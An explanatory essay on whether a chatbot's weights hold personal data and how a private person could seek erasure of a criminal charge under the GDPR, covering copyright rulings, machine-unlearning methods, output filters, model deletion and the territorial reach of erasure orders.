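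Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that they held these six works. Suno also blamed GEMA's repeated prompting. The court held that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same. A suggestive prompt, which pushes the model towards a particular result, would be different.

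The court also found it irrelevant that the model had discarded detail. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which drops much of a recording but still contains the song, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. It added that a reproduction need not come out the same way each time. Suno can appeal, and Conventus Law expects any appeal to address the definition of memorisation and the 176 prompts.

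Frosio (2025) thinks the first judgment misreads how machine learning works and wrongly labels memorisation as reproduction. The Munich judges compared the prompt with the output and asked where the difference could have come from. That is a sound way to find out what the weights contain, even though the model has no file called "Daddy Cool". The conclusion that the weights therefore contain a "copy" in the legal sense is easier to dispute.

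Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy and note that the statute and earlier cases give little help. Nine songs that appear in response to simple prompts would probably meet this test, but a melody that takes up to 176 attempts to extract might not.

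### What the EU's highest court may decide

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the CJEU. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its articles in answers and in training. According to Hong, Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that memorisation of text cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced the publisher's articles.

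An advocate general gives the judges independent, non-binding advice before they rule. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" under a heading stating that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. This discussion belongs to what Szpunar calls the hypothetical part of the case, since nothing supports the assumption that Gemini's models were trained on the articles in the case. He warned that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional. According to the CJEU's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training.

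He advised the judges to reject the questions about training as inadmissible and to rule only on the chatbot's answers. If they follow him, they will probably not decide whether a model is a copy. The law professor Philipp Hacker had predicted in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that they could leave that question aside. Even a clear answer would be about copyright, not personal data.

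### How far the copyright cases help Markova

*Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, argues that the first Munich judgment has consequences for data protection, because the GDPR question also depends on whether a model stores data. The factual finding does carry over. If weights can hold the words of a song, they can hold a sentence about a person, and the Hamburg authority's general claim that models store no personal data cannot be right. A regulator could also use the Munich method by switching off retrieval and asking the chatbot an open question such as "Who is Elena Markova, the nurse in Lyon?" If the answer mentions a theft charge from 2013, and answers about invented nurses do not, the charge must have come from the weights. A "yes" to "Was she charged with theft?" would prove much less, since the question supplies the accusation.

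The legal conclusions carry over less well, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while data protection covers the information itself. Szpunar emphasises that the press publishers' right does not extend to the mere facts in an article. A model could therefore contain the fact that prosecutors charged Markova without containing a copy of any newspaper report about her or infringing anyone's copyright. A finding like the one in *Getty* would not help the company against her. Conversely, a model that has memorised "Daddy Cool" may contain nothing about a private individual.

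Copyright and data protection law also treat errors differently. A melody reproduced so inaccurately that nobody recognises it does not infringe the songwriter's rights, but a false statement about Markova can still be personal data. The EDPB expressly includes inaccurate data extracted from a model's statistical relationships.

The Munich reasoning fits Markova's case least well on the number of attempts. GEMA knew the songs, so it could recognise the right melody among 176 outputs, but an employer who asks about Markova does not know the truth about her. If the chatbot mentions theft in one answer out of 176, and fraud, assault or a nursing award in others, an employer who reads them all cannot tell which to believe and learns little about her. Most people ask only once, though, and anyone who gets the true answer may well act on it. A rare output is therefore weak evidence that the weights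 contain usable information about her, but it can still harm her, and the GDPR applies to that output whether or not the weights themselves contain personal data.

Her case for erasure from the weights is strongest if the model often produces the charge in answer to open questions, and does so much more often for her name than for invented names. Her case is weak if the charge appears only when the user supplies most of the story. If the company can show that nobody is reasonably likely to extract the charge from the model, even with direct access to the weights, the model contains nothing about it for her to have erased. Her request would then cover only the reports in the training files, any pages the chatbot retrieves, and its answers.

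## Ways to comply: retraining, unlearning, filtering and deletion

If Elena Markova can show that the chatbot's weights contain the theft charge, the company could respond by retraining the model without the newspaper reports, adjusting the existing weights, filtering the chatbot's answers, or deleting the model. The costs of these remedies differ enormously, and a filter leaves the charge in the weights.

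Whichever remedy the company chooses, it also has to delete its stored copies of the reports. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that changing a model's weights can leave the information in documents the chatbot retrieves, in caches, or in its saved memory of earlier conversations. Deleting these records is mostly ordinary database work.

Training files are harder to search because they are so large. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance on such requests from the French authority CNIL, gives the example of a developer that asks people for the addresses of the web pages concerned and keeps an index of the addresses it has scraped. Markova could supply the addresses of the newspaper reports, but she may not know about every repost. The next crawl could collect the reports again, so the company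 would need a rejection list of pages to skip, which CNIL mentions as a measure developers could adopt.

### Retraining without the data

To retrain, the company takes the reports out of the training collection, resets the weights to random starting values and repeats the whole training run. It must then teach the model to follow instructions again and repeat the safety tests. The new model has learned nothing from the deleted reports, and CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. But if the company missed a repost, the model may still connect Markova with the charge.

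The obvious objection to retraining is its cost. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 31 million hours of graphics processor time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating the run to remove a handful of articles would cost about $62 million.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer divides the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each one independently, and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. When someone asks to have a document removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard to training in slices and saves the model's weights before each slice, so retraining can start from the last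 version saved before the document was added.

With 20 equal shards, removing one document costs at most about 5% of a full run, or roughly $3 million in the example above. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A randomly placed document misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/20, so n documents all miss it with probability (1 − 1/20)ⁿ. The expected share of shards that need retraining is therefore:

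1 − (1 − 1/20)ⁿ

For 60 documents this is about 0.95, so the developer has to retrain about 19 of the 20 models. Handling the requests one at a time would take even more computation, since sixty retrainings at 5% of a full run each add up to three full runs.

Sixty requests are very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. One person's request can also affect many shards. If ten articles and reposts mention Markova's charge, removing them would require retraining about 40% of the models on average. The developer could keep related documents in one shard, but it would have to know in advance which documents are related.

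SISA is also poorly suited to language models. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the company must run twenty models to answer one question. Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, which sort items into categories. SISA was about 4.6 times faster than full retraining for shopping records, but only about 1.4 times faster for ImageNet, a large collection of images, with a small loss of accuracy.

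Both full retraining and SISA are exact methods of machine unlearning. Training is partly random, so retraining without the reports could produce many slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning through probabilities: the method must produce every possible set of weights with the same probability as training without the forget set would. An approximate method only has to come close:

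Dist(P_unlearned, P_retrained) ≤ τ

Dist measures the difference between the two probability distributions, and τ is the largest difference the developer accepts. The comparison can cover the models' weights or their behaviour. So two developers can both report approximate unlearning and mean quite different things.

### Adjusting the existing weights

Most approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Training works by minimising a number called the loss, and Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give the loss for gradient ascent as:

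L_GA = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

Here x could be "In 2013 prosecutors in Lyon charged Elena Markova with", y is the newspaper's continuation, and p is the probability the model gives to y after x. Ordinary training raises this average, and gradient ascent lowers it in small steps.

The loss has no lower limit because it is based on the logarithm of the probability. Cutting the probability of "theft" from 0.6 to 0.06 lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.006 lowers it by another 2.3. The method can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped mentioning theft. The model uses the same weights to write other text, so it may get worse at writing about other nurses and other thefts, and eventually at writing anything.

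Developers often add a second term, which they compute on a retain set, a collection of text that the model should still handle well:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The retain term grows when the model does worse on this text or, in another version, when its word probabilities diverge from the original model's. The number λ sets the retain term's weight relative to forgetting. For Markova, the retain set might include reports of other theft charges in Lyon and pages about the dentist who shares her name. The set cannot include everything the model knows, and the term does not directly protect what the set leaves out.

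Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term instead. It compares the passage's current probability p with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Taking the derivative shows that, for each passage, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by:

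2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where r = p/p₀

At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The changes to the weights therefore shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce the passage. Ren and colleagues report a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

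NPO reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. According to Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Short paper*, approximate methods need far less computing than retraining but usually produce models that perform worse than retrained ones, and performance may fall exponentially as a developer removes more data. A company that successfully removes Markova's charge may be unable to do the same for ten thousand other people. Performance can also drop mainly for particular groups of people, which may conflict with the GDPR's fairness principle. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to stay accurate, which gives companies with such systems another reason to hesitate.

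Unlearning, even by exact methods, can expose the person it should protect. Someone who questioned the chatbot before and after the change could compare the answers and notice what had disappeared. Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers used such comparisons to recover the removed training data with high confidence.

### The argument over the word "unlearning"

Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent and NPO remove information from a model. Ren and colleagues class them as methods that aim to remove information, but note recent findings that many of these methods may in practice only suppress it, so that the model still encodes the information but is less likely to output it. Yoon and colleagues class both as suppression, because neither guarantees a model like one that had never learned from the data.

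Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data, with the result compared to a model retrained without that data. A request to forget a person or a fact is a different problem, because someone must first decide what it covers. In their example, "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his works, quotations from them or discussion of adaptations. They would call most methods for such requests suppression, editing or alignment.

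Markova's request is closer to the Stephen King example. She wants the chatbot to stop connecting her with the charge, and she cares about the newspaper reports mainly because the connection came from them. Perfectly unlearning those reports would still not achieve this if another page in the training data mentioned the charge. Yoon and colleagues accept this, arguing that a correctly unlearned model should be able to give an answer if the remaining data contain it.

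Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues made a related argument, addressed partly to policymakers, in *Machine unlearning doesn't do what you think* (2025). After information is removed from a model, the model may still produce it from other things it has learned. Suppressing an output leaves the information in the model. They add that changing a model does not let developers control what people do with its outputs.

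Personal information in a chatbot does most of its harm when someone reads the chatbot's answers, which is an argument for requiring only that the answers not reveal it. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often a sufficient goal, but they don't think it justifies a claim to have removed the data. They cite studies in which a little further training brought back supposedly removed information. Quantisation, a routine way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely, also brought it back, so the model cannot have lost it.

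An order to "unlearn the theft charge" would therefore be unclear. A regulator would do better to specify whether the company must remove the influence of certain documents, prevent certain answers, or both. Markova has reason to want both, because the answers can lose her a job, and the GDPR also covers any personal data left in the weights.

### Output filters

A filter is software that checks the question, the draft answer or both while someone is using the chatbot, and blocks or rewrites any answer that mentions the charge against Markova. It costs much less than retraining and can start sooner. But it does not change the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter.

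CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the company shows that they are effective and robust, meaning that nobody can circumvent them. Taken literally, that condition is very hard to meet. Grasshoff and colleagues point to documented ways around such filters and doubt that they can be more than an emergency measure when every other option is disproportionate.

CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have made requests. For instance, software could replace personal names with pseudonyms in the outputs of a system that doesn't need to produce personal data, such as a model that summarises insurance claims. But a general chatbot has to be able to name politicians and novelists, so its operator would probably need a blacklist for people like Markova.

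CNIL wants the operator to keep that list secure and to check whether the filter itself reveals who has objected. Blocking answers changes the statistical pattern of a chatbot's outputs, and an attacker could use that change to identify those people.

OpenAI has argued that blocking can go too far. A public figure complained that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for him. According to G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, the company answered that the only effective remedy was to stop ChatGPT from producing any personal data about him, which would unjustifiably restrict freedom of expression and access to information. That argument is much weaker in Markova's case because she is not a public figure, and a filter that targets answers about her and the subject of the charge would still let the chatbot say other things about her, even if the filter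 sometimes made mistakes.

### Deleting the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models or algorithms along with the data used to build them.

| Company | Year | What the FTC ordered it to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Data it had obtained from Facebook users, and any algorithms or equations that came from those data |
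| Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app | 2021 | Face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Data it had collected from children without parental consent, and algorithms derived from them |
| Ring, a maker of home security cameras | 2023 | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and models and algorithms derived from them |
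| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Images from its face recognition system, and algorithms it had developed with them |

Everalbum is the clearest example. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to develop its own face recognition technology. If the FTC had required it to delete only the photos, Everalbum could have kept profiting from that technology.

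Deleting a model is technically simpler than unlearning, because nobody has to find particular data in the weights or check whether they have gone. But it also removes everything else the model can do, which was easier to justify when the disputed data were central to a specialised product. Markova's reports are a few pages among billions, and deleting a general chatbot because of them would take it away from all its users.

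European regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The EDPB's 2024 opinion lists erasing the model among the measures an authority may impose when a company has developed it unlawfully, if doing so is proportionate. Deletion is therefore mainly a sanction for how a company trained its model, but an individual erasure request can lead to it indirectly. G'sell points out that a company that retrains to comply with a request has to discard the old model, since the old weights still contain the data.

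### Whether the law requires retraining

Article 17 requires the controller to erase personal data but does not mention models. In *Algorithms that Forget* (2023), Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue that the article entitles a person to demand full retraining. They call full retraining the only current unlearning method "with a theoretically proven guarantee" (quoted in Grasshoff et al.). SISA also offers a guarantee, but it does not work for a model that the developer trained in the usual way, on all the data at once.

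The wording of the GDPR gives some support to the view that cost does not excuse a controller from erasing data. A controller that has made data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, and may consider the cost of doing so. It also need not notify recipients of the data about an erasure if this would take disproportionate effort. The duty to erase has no similar exception for cost, which suggests that the drafters left it out deliberately.

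CNIL takes the opposite view and lets a company weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against its freedom to conduct a business. How far a measure limits that freedom depends on whether it is feasible and how much computing, energy, staff and money it would take.

The guidance illustrates this with two requests. In the first, a public figure asks a company to erase their data from a language model that correctly describes the offices public figures hold. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. The second concerns a model for insurers that reveals details of how an insurer settled a customer's claim. The company must in principle offer the customer a way to deal with the data in the model.

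CNIL bases this weighing on the view that erasure claims mostly follow from the right to object, and a company can override an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds. That view is plausible when the processing was lawful and the person objects for reasons of their own. It is less convincing when the company had no right to process the data, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure that requires no such weighing. Markova would therefore have a stronger claim to retraining if she could show that the company broke the law when it trained on the reports.

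A company could also try to avoid the question of cost by arguing that it cannot identify the person in its data. The GDPR relaxes the duty to act on a request when a controller can demonstrate this. CNIL says that developers generally cannot, at present, identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person without further information from that person. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of the GDPR rule would let companies avoid acting on requests. CNIL's recommendations limit that risk, since the company should ask Markova for prompts that reveal her data and then test the model itself. If those tests produce the charge, the company can hardly claim that it is unable to identify her.

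Even under CNIL's approach, the company should not simply refuse Markova's request. She is a private person, unlike the public figure in the first example, and the charge could do her serious harm. The company should at least delete the reports from its training files and filter the model's answers until it next retrains the model. CNIL lets companies collect requests and handle several in one retraining. If the work is complex, a company can extend the one-month deadline by two months, and CNIL suggests filters where retraining would take longer.

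The dispute may thus have less effect on companies that train new models regularly. Paying $62 million to remove Markova's reports from an existing model is hard to defend, but leaving them out of an already planned training run costs very little. Juliussen and colleagues would still object that the charge stays in the current weights until then, possibly for years. If the company never retrains, CNIL's approach can leave it there permanently, though CNIL adds that a refusal justified today may not be once unlearning methods improve.

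### Blocking outputs under the Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are considering a rule that would expressly allow a company to block outputs instead of removing data from a model. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The rule would accompany a new exception that lets companies process sensitive data while developing or running AI.

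Under the Commission's text, reprinted in a position paper by the European dentists' association CED (2026), a company relying on the exception must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in its training files or model, it "shall remove such data". If removal "requires disproportionate effort", the company must still "effectively protect" the data, without undue delay, from being used in the system's outputs or made available to third parties.

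The member states have since narrowed the exception. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an explanatory note from April 2026, limits it to "incidental and residual" processing, in which a company picks up sensitive data unintentionally. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft that also excludes data from users' prompts. That draft gives re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort, so a company might not have to retrain.

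The negotiating position that the member states adopted on 21 October 2026 may be stricter, since Cornelißen describes its fallback as applying where deletion is technically impossible. If that is the whole test, a company could not use the fallback just because deletion is expensive. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. The member states, the Parliament and the Commission must then negotiate a final text.

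The digital rights network EDRi (2026) complains that the exception would let sensitive data remain in AI systems. EAIF (2026) supports the exception but says that the duty to find and remove sensitive data creates a paradox, because a company has to process the data to detect them. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that the amendments left little real simplification for AI.

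The clause covers sensitive data such as health information but not data about criminal offences, so it would not apply to Markova. It would apply to an allegation like the one in the Canadian case, which revealed someone's HIV status.

Companies could still cite the clause against her, arguing that if blocking outputs is enough for health data, it should be enough for an old theft charge. But the clause deals with sensitive data that a company collected despite trying to avoid it, and its wording does not limit the right to erasure. A patient whose diagnosis remained in a model's weights could request erasure under Article 17, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the filter was enough.

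## Territory: national, European or worldwide erasure

A company that filters its chatbot's answers can choose which users the filter applies to. It could hide Elena Markova's theft charge from users in France, or in the whole EU, and still show it to everyone else. But if the same model serves every country, deleting the charge from the weights removes it for users everywhere, including Toronto and Texas.

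Courts first dealt with territory in cases about search engines, where it was less of a problem. Delisting a result leaves the index unchanged, so the operator can always hide the result from only some users.

### Google v CNIL

Google used to run national versions of its search engine at addresses such as google.fr and google.de, alongside google.com. After *Google Spain*, it delisted pages only on the versions for EU member states, so someone in Paris could still find a delisted article by switching to google.com.

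In May 2015 CNIL ordered Google to apply the delistings it granted to every version of its search engine. Google refused, but after the deadline it offered to add a geo-filter, which would hide the links on all versions from users whose IP addresses appeared to be in the data subject's country. A user in Lyon would not have been able to find a French person's delisted article on google.com, but a user in Brussels still would. CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

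Google asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the fine, arguing that worldwide delisting interfered with other countries' affairs and restricted freedom of expression disproportionately. The French judges asked the CJEU how far a delisting must extend, and the CJEU answered in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019).

EU law had to apply to google.com before anyone could order a delisting there. The Conseil d'État had found that all national versions of Google's search engine drew their results from the same databases and index. People in France could use any version, and Google redirected users from one to another. The court therefore treated the search engine as a single processing operation, tied to the advertising that Google's French subsidiary sold. The CJEU accepted that EU data protection law covers this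 operation, even though much of it happens outside the EU.

That settled which law applied, but not how far the remedy went. Here the CJEU accepted much of CNIL's argument. It said that worldwide delisting would meet the law's aim of strong protection "in full". People outside the EU can find a link as easily as people inside it, and their access can have "immediate and substantial effects" on someone whose life is centred in the EU. The court concluded that EU lawmakers would therefore be entitled to require worldwide delisting.

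The judges found that EU lawmakers had not imposed a duty to delist worldwide, so EU law does not "currently" oblige a search engine to do so. Many countries have no right to delisting or approach it differently, and the balance between privacy and freedom of information "is likely to vary significantly around the world". The wording of Article 17 of the GDPR strikes that balance only for the EU. The GDPR also gives national authorities procedures for reaching a joint decision when the public's interest in some information differs between member states, but it has no procedure for taking account of the public's interest outside the EU.

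The default is the whole EU, because the GDPR applies directly in every member state and aims for the same level of protection in all of them. The judges accepted that the result may still differ between countries. For example, a French politician's old conviction might matter to voters in France but to hardly anyone in Finland.

Within the EU, the operator must prevent people who search for the name from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them. By the time of the judgment, Google had started choosing results by the user's apparent location, whichever Google web address the user typed. The CJEU left it to the Conseil d'État to decide whether that was enough. The standard can be met even if some users get around the filter, as some can with any filter based on location. For example, someone in Lyon can appear to be in Texas by using a virtual private network (VPN), which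 routes traffic through a server elsewhere.

### Worldwide orders in France and Italy

The CJEU added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide delisting either. A national authority or court may order it after weighing the person's privacy against freedom of information "in the light of national standards of protection of fundamental rights". On the day of the ruling, CNIL acknowledged in *Right to be forgotten* (2019) that the CJEU had not followed its general approach, but said it could still order worldwide delisting where individual cases justified it.

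In March 2020 the Conseil d'État annulled CNIL's fine against Google, as Blocman (2020) reports in *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing*. CNIL had defended the fine by relying on the power that the CJEU left to national authorities. The Conseil d'État replied that no legislation then in force provided for delisting outside the member states, and that an authority could order it only after weighing the rights involved, which CNIL had not done. CNIL had demanded worldwide delisting as a general rule, so it had no particular person's circumstances to weigh.

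These two reasons could lead to different outcomes in a later case. If the missing assessment was the real defect, CNIL could correct it by examining one person's request closely. A deputy described the ruling this way in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. But if French law does not give CNIL the power, only parliament can grant it, and Blocman's account suggests that the Conseil d'État meant this too.

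Italy's highest court reached the opposite result in November 2022, on facts very close to Markova's. News reports described a criminal case that a judge later closed because the accusation was unfounded. According to *Sul diritto all'oblio e obblighi di deindicizzazione globale* (Peron, 2023), the person concerned had personal and professional interests outside Europe. Google had already voluntarily removed the links from its European versions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to remove them from the other versions too. A court in Milan limited the order to the EU, and the Garante appealed.

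The Court of Cassation sided with the Garante. Apa and Foco's *The Italian Court of Cassation allows global delisting/removal orders against search engines* (2023) explains that the court relied on the power the CJEU had left open, and on another CJEU ruling that allowed a worldwide order against Facebook. The court based the right to be forgotten on the Italian constitution's protection of personal dignity. Italian authorities may therefore order delisting on every version of a search engine, provided they first weigh privacy against freedom of information by Italian standards. The court recognised that such orders might conflict with other countries' laws, according to Global Data Review's *Google loses another global right to be forgotten appeal* (2022).

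So a nurse in Milan could obtain a worldwide order that a nurse in Lyon probably could not. If the chatbot company has its main EU office in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally lead Markova's case, but the CJEU did not say which country's standards apply when authorities in several countries handle the same complaint.

### Equustek and the American injunction

Two years before *Google v CNIL*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google. Equustek, which makes networking devices in British Columbia, had accused its distributor Datalink of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. A judge prohibited Datalink from doing business online, but the company left the province and kept selling through a changing set of websites. Google removed some 300 results from google.ca. In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to de-index Datalink's websites worldwide.

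The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in 2017. *Worldwide de-indexing order against Google upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (Sookman, 2017) quotes the judgment at length; Sookman's law firm represented several music and publishing groups in the case. Google did business in British Columbia, so the courts there had authority over it and could restrict its conduct anywhere in the world if that was necessary to make an order effective. Most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have prevented most of the harm. Google could easily remove the sites. The majority saw no realistic prospect that the order would offend another country's basic values, since it stopped unlawful sales. If Google had evidence that complying would force it to break foreign law, it could ask the Canadian courts to change the order.

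Google instead obtained an injunction from a federal court in California in November 2017 against enforcing the order in the United States. Equustek did not contest the case, so *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court's Delisting Order* (Goldman, 2017) describes the result as basically a default judgment. The judge relied only on Section 230, a US statute under which an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provides. He left open whether the Canadian order also violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

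Google then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to end the order, citing the Californian ruling. Justice Smith refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). He pointed out that no American law prohibited Google from removing Datalink's websites. The Canadian order took away a choice from Google, as injunctions often do, but it did not force Google to break the law. The Californian ruling meant only that nobody could enforce the order through American courts. Goldman had expected Google would probably keep complying anyway, since the Canadian courts could still punish it in Canada.

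Justice Smith's distinction between losing a choice and breaking the law applies to erasure. American law allows a chatbot to mention Markova's charge but does not require it to, so a company that leaves the charge out of its chatbot's answers in Texas breaks no American speech law.

In other respects *Equustek* is a weak precedent for Markova. The Canadian judges thought most countries would disapprove of selling products made with stolen secrets, but many countries believe a true report of a criminal charge deserves strong protection as speech. The order was controversial even on its own facts. In *The Equustek case explained*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 lists it with other rulings that restrict expression worldwide.

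### X Corp and the limits of geo-filtering

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove it from 65 web addresses. X hid the posts from users who appeared to be in Australia. Meta and Reddit had completely removed the posts identified on their platforms.

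Under the Australian statute, a service has removed material when none of its users in Australia can access it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing* argues that X had not met this definition, because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video at about 60 of the 65 addresses. Hiding the posts from everyone would solve that problem, but a duty that concerned only Australian viewers would then restrict what people in every other country could see.

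In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary injunction he had granted requiring X to hide the posts from all users. As A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* explains, he thought the Commissioner's reading of the law clashed with the comity of nations, the principle that countries respect one another's authority, because it would have made Australian law govern X's dealings with its users worldwide. Other countries would most likely have "ignored or disparaged" such a notice, he wrote in a passage quoted in The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. He accepted that X could have removed the posts without breaking any law, but said that this was not the test and that Parliament would have to state clearly that it wanted the Commissioner to have worldwide powers.

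Justice Kennett was ruling on a temporary measure, and the Commissioner later dropped the case, so Australian courts never gave a final answer. Still, under both his reasoning and the CJEU's "seriously discourage" standard, the existence of VPNs is not a sufficient reason to remove something worldwide.

Equustek got its worldwide order partly because the people who caused its losses were abroad. The Australian statute protected viewers in Australia, and someone watching the video in Peru did not harm those viewers. Markova's case is closer to Equustek's here, since a recruiter abroad can turn her down after reading about the charge.

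### Clearview AI and the location of the person

The disputes over Google and X were about where the user is. Canadian privacy commissioners took a different approach to Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from public websites. Its software converts each face into a numerical identifier. A client, usually a police force, uploads a picture and receives matching photographs with links to their sources.

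In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner prohibited Clearview from offering its facial recognition service to clients in the province. The order also required Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of individuals in British Columbia without their consent, and to delete those it already had. This second requirement depends on where the person pictured is, rather than where the client is, so deletion protects a woman in Vancouver from searches by police in Texas as well as by police in her own city.

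In litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to stop collecting the faces of that state's residents and to block clients' searches of those it held. It told the commissioner that it could not do the same for British Columbia, but did not explain why. A judge upheld the order in 2024, finding it reasonable to reject what she called a "bald assertion" that Clearview could not comply, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*.

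Clearview lost again in February 2026, in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia (*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*). It had stopped marketing its service in the province in 2020 but kept collecting facial data from people there, and all three judges thought this connected it enough to British Columbia for the order to apply. They also found the order enforceable. According to Torkin Manes' article on the case, they considered its terms a proportionate balance between enforceability and practical flexibility.

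Clearview also challenged similar orders in Alberta and Québec. In May 2025 the Alberta court found that the province's consent rule restricted freedom of expression too broadly because it would also cover ordinary search engines. A rule that protects local people from searches made anywhere in the world may therefore be easier to defend when applied to a face recognition company than to a service the public uses to find information.

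Clearview's database is more like a model than a list of search results is, since it stores numbers that software has computed from material on the web. But every face has its own record, which Clearview can delete without affecting anyone else's. Clearview's difficulty was working out which faces came from British Columbia. A chatbot company knows who Markova is, but its model has no record of her to delete.

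### One model for every country

A company normally trains a model once and runs copies of it in data centres around the world. If it retrains the model without the newspaper reports, or reduces their influence by approximate unlearning, the change reaches all users when the new weights replace the old ones.

The company could avoid this by running two versions of the model, one without the charge for European users and the original for everyone else. That would roughly double the work of testing and updating the model. It would take less work to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that software loads alongside the main ones. The company could train the adapter to suppress the charge and load it only for European users. For Markova, both options would amount to geo-filtering, because the company would keep using the original weights. If those weights contain her personal data,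 the company would still not have erased it.

A chatbot company may be better able to run a geo-filter than a search engine. Besides the IP address, it may have an account with a phone number and a billing address, so it could still give a user in Lyon with a VPN the European answers. The operator has to "seriously discourage" circumvention, and requiring it to check details it already holds seems modest.

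The filter works less well when other companies build products on the model. If a recruitment firm's server in Virginia sends the model a question from a user in Lyon, the chatbot company sees an American address. It could require its business customers to pass on the user's country, or apply the filter to all their questions. ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" covered only the consumer apps, and a geo-filter with the same gap would not cover many of the employers Markova is worried about.

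### Should the remedy be a filter or removal?

The CJEU's reasons for limiting delisting to the EU support using filters rather than changing the model. If many countries would let their citizens read about the charge, a French regulator should not prevent that by changing a model those citizens also use. Goldman objects more generally to worldwide orders because, if every country can issue them, a claimant needs only one country whose law prohibits the material, and the strictest laws come to determine what everyone can read.

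Shared weights make this problem worse because a fact removed for one country is removed for all. Suppose that each of 100 countries independently required the removal of a different, random 1% of the facts in a model. About 37% of the facts (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain for everyone. Real demands would overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a fact would still survive only if no country had successfully demanded its removal. Some countries would want to protect corrupt officials. People can discover that a search engine hides a link in one country by running the same search in another, but after a change to the shared weights, no user anywhere has the fuller version to compare.

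A filter is also easy to reverse. If Markova later stands for mayor of Lyon, the company can stop hiding the charge the same day, whereas restoring it after erasing it from the weights would take more training.

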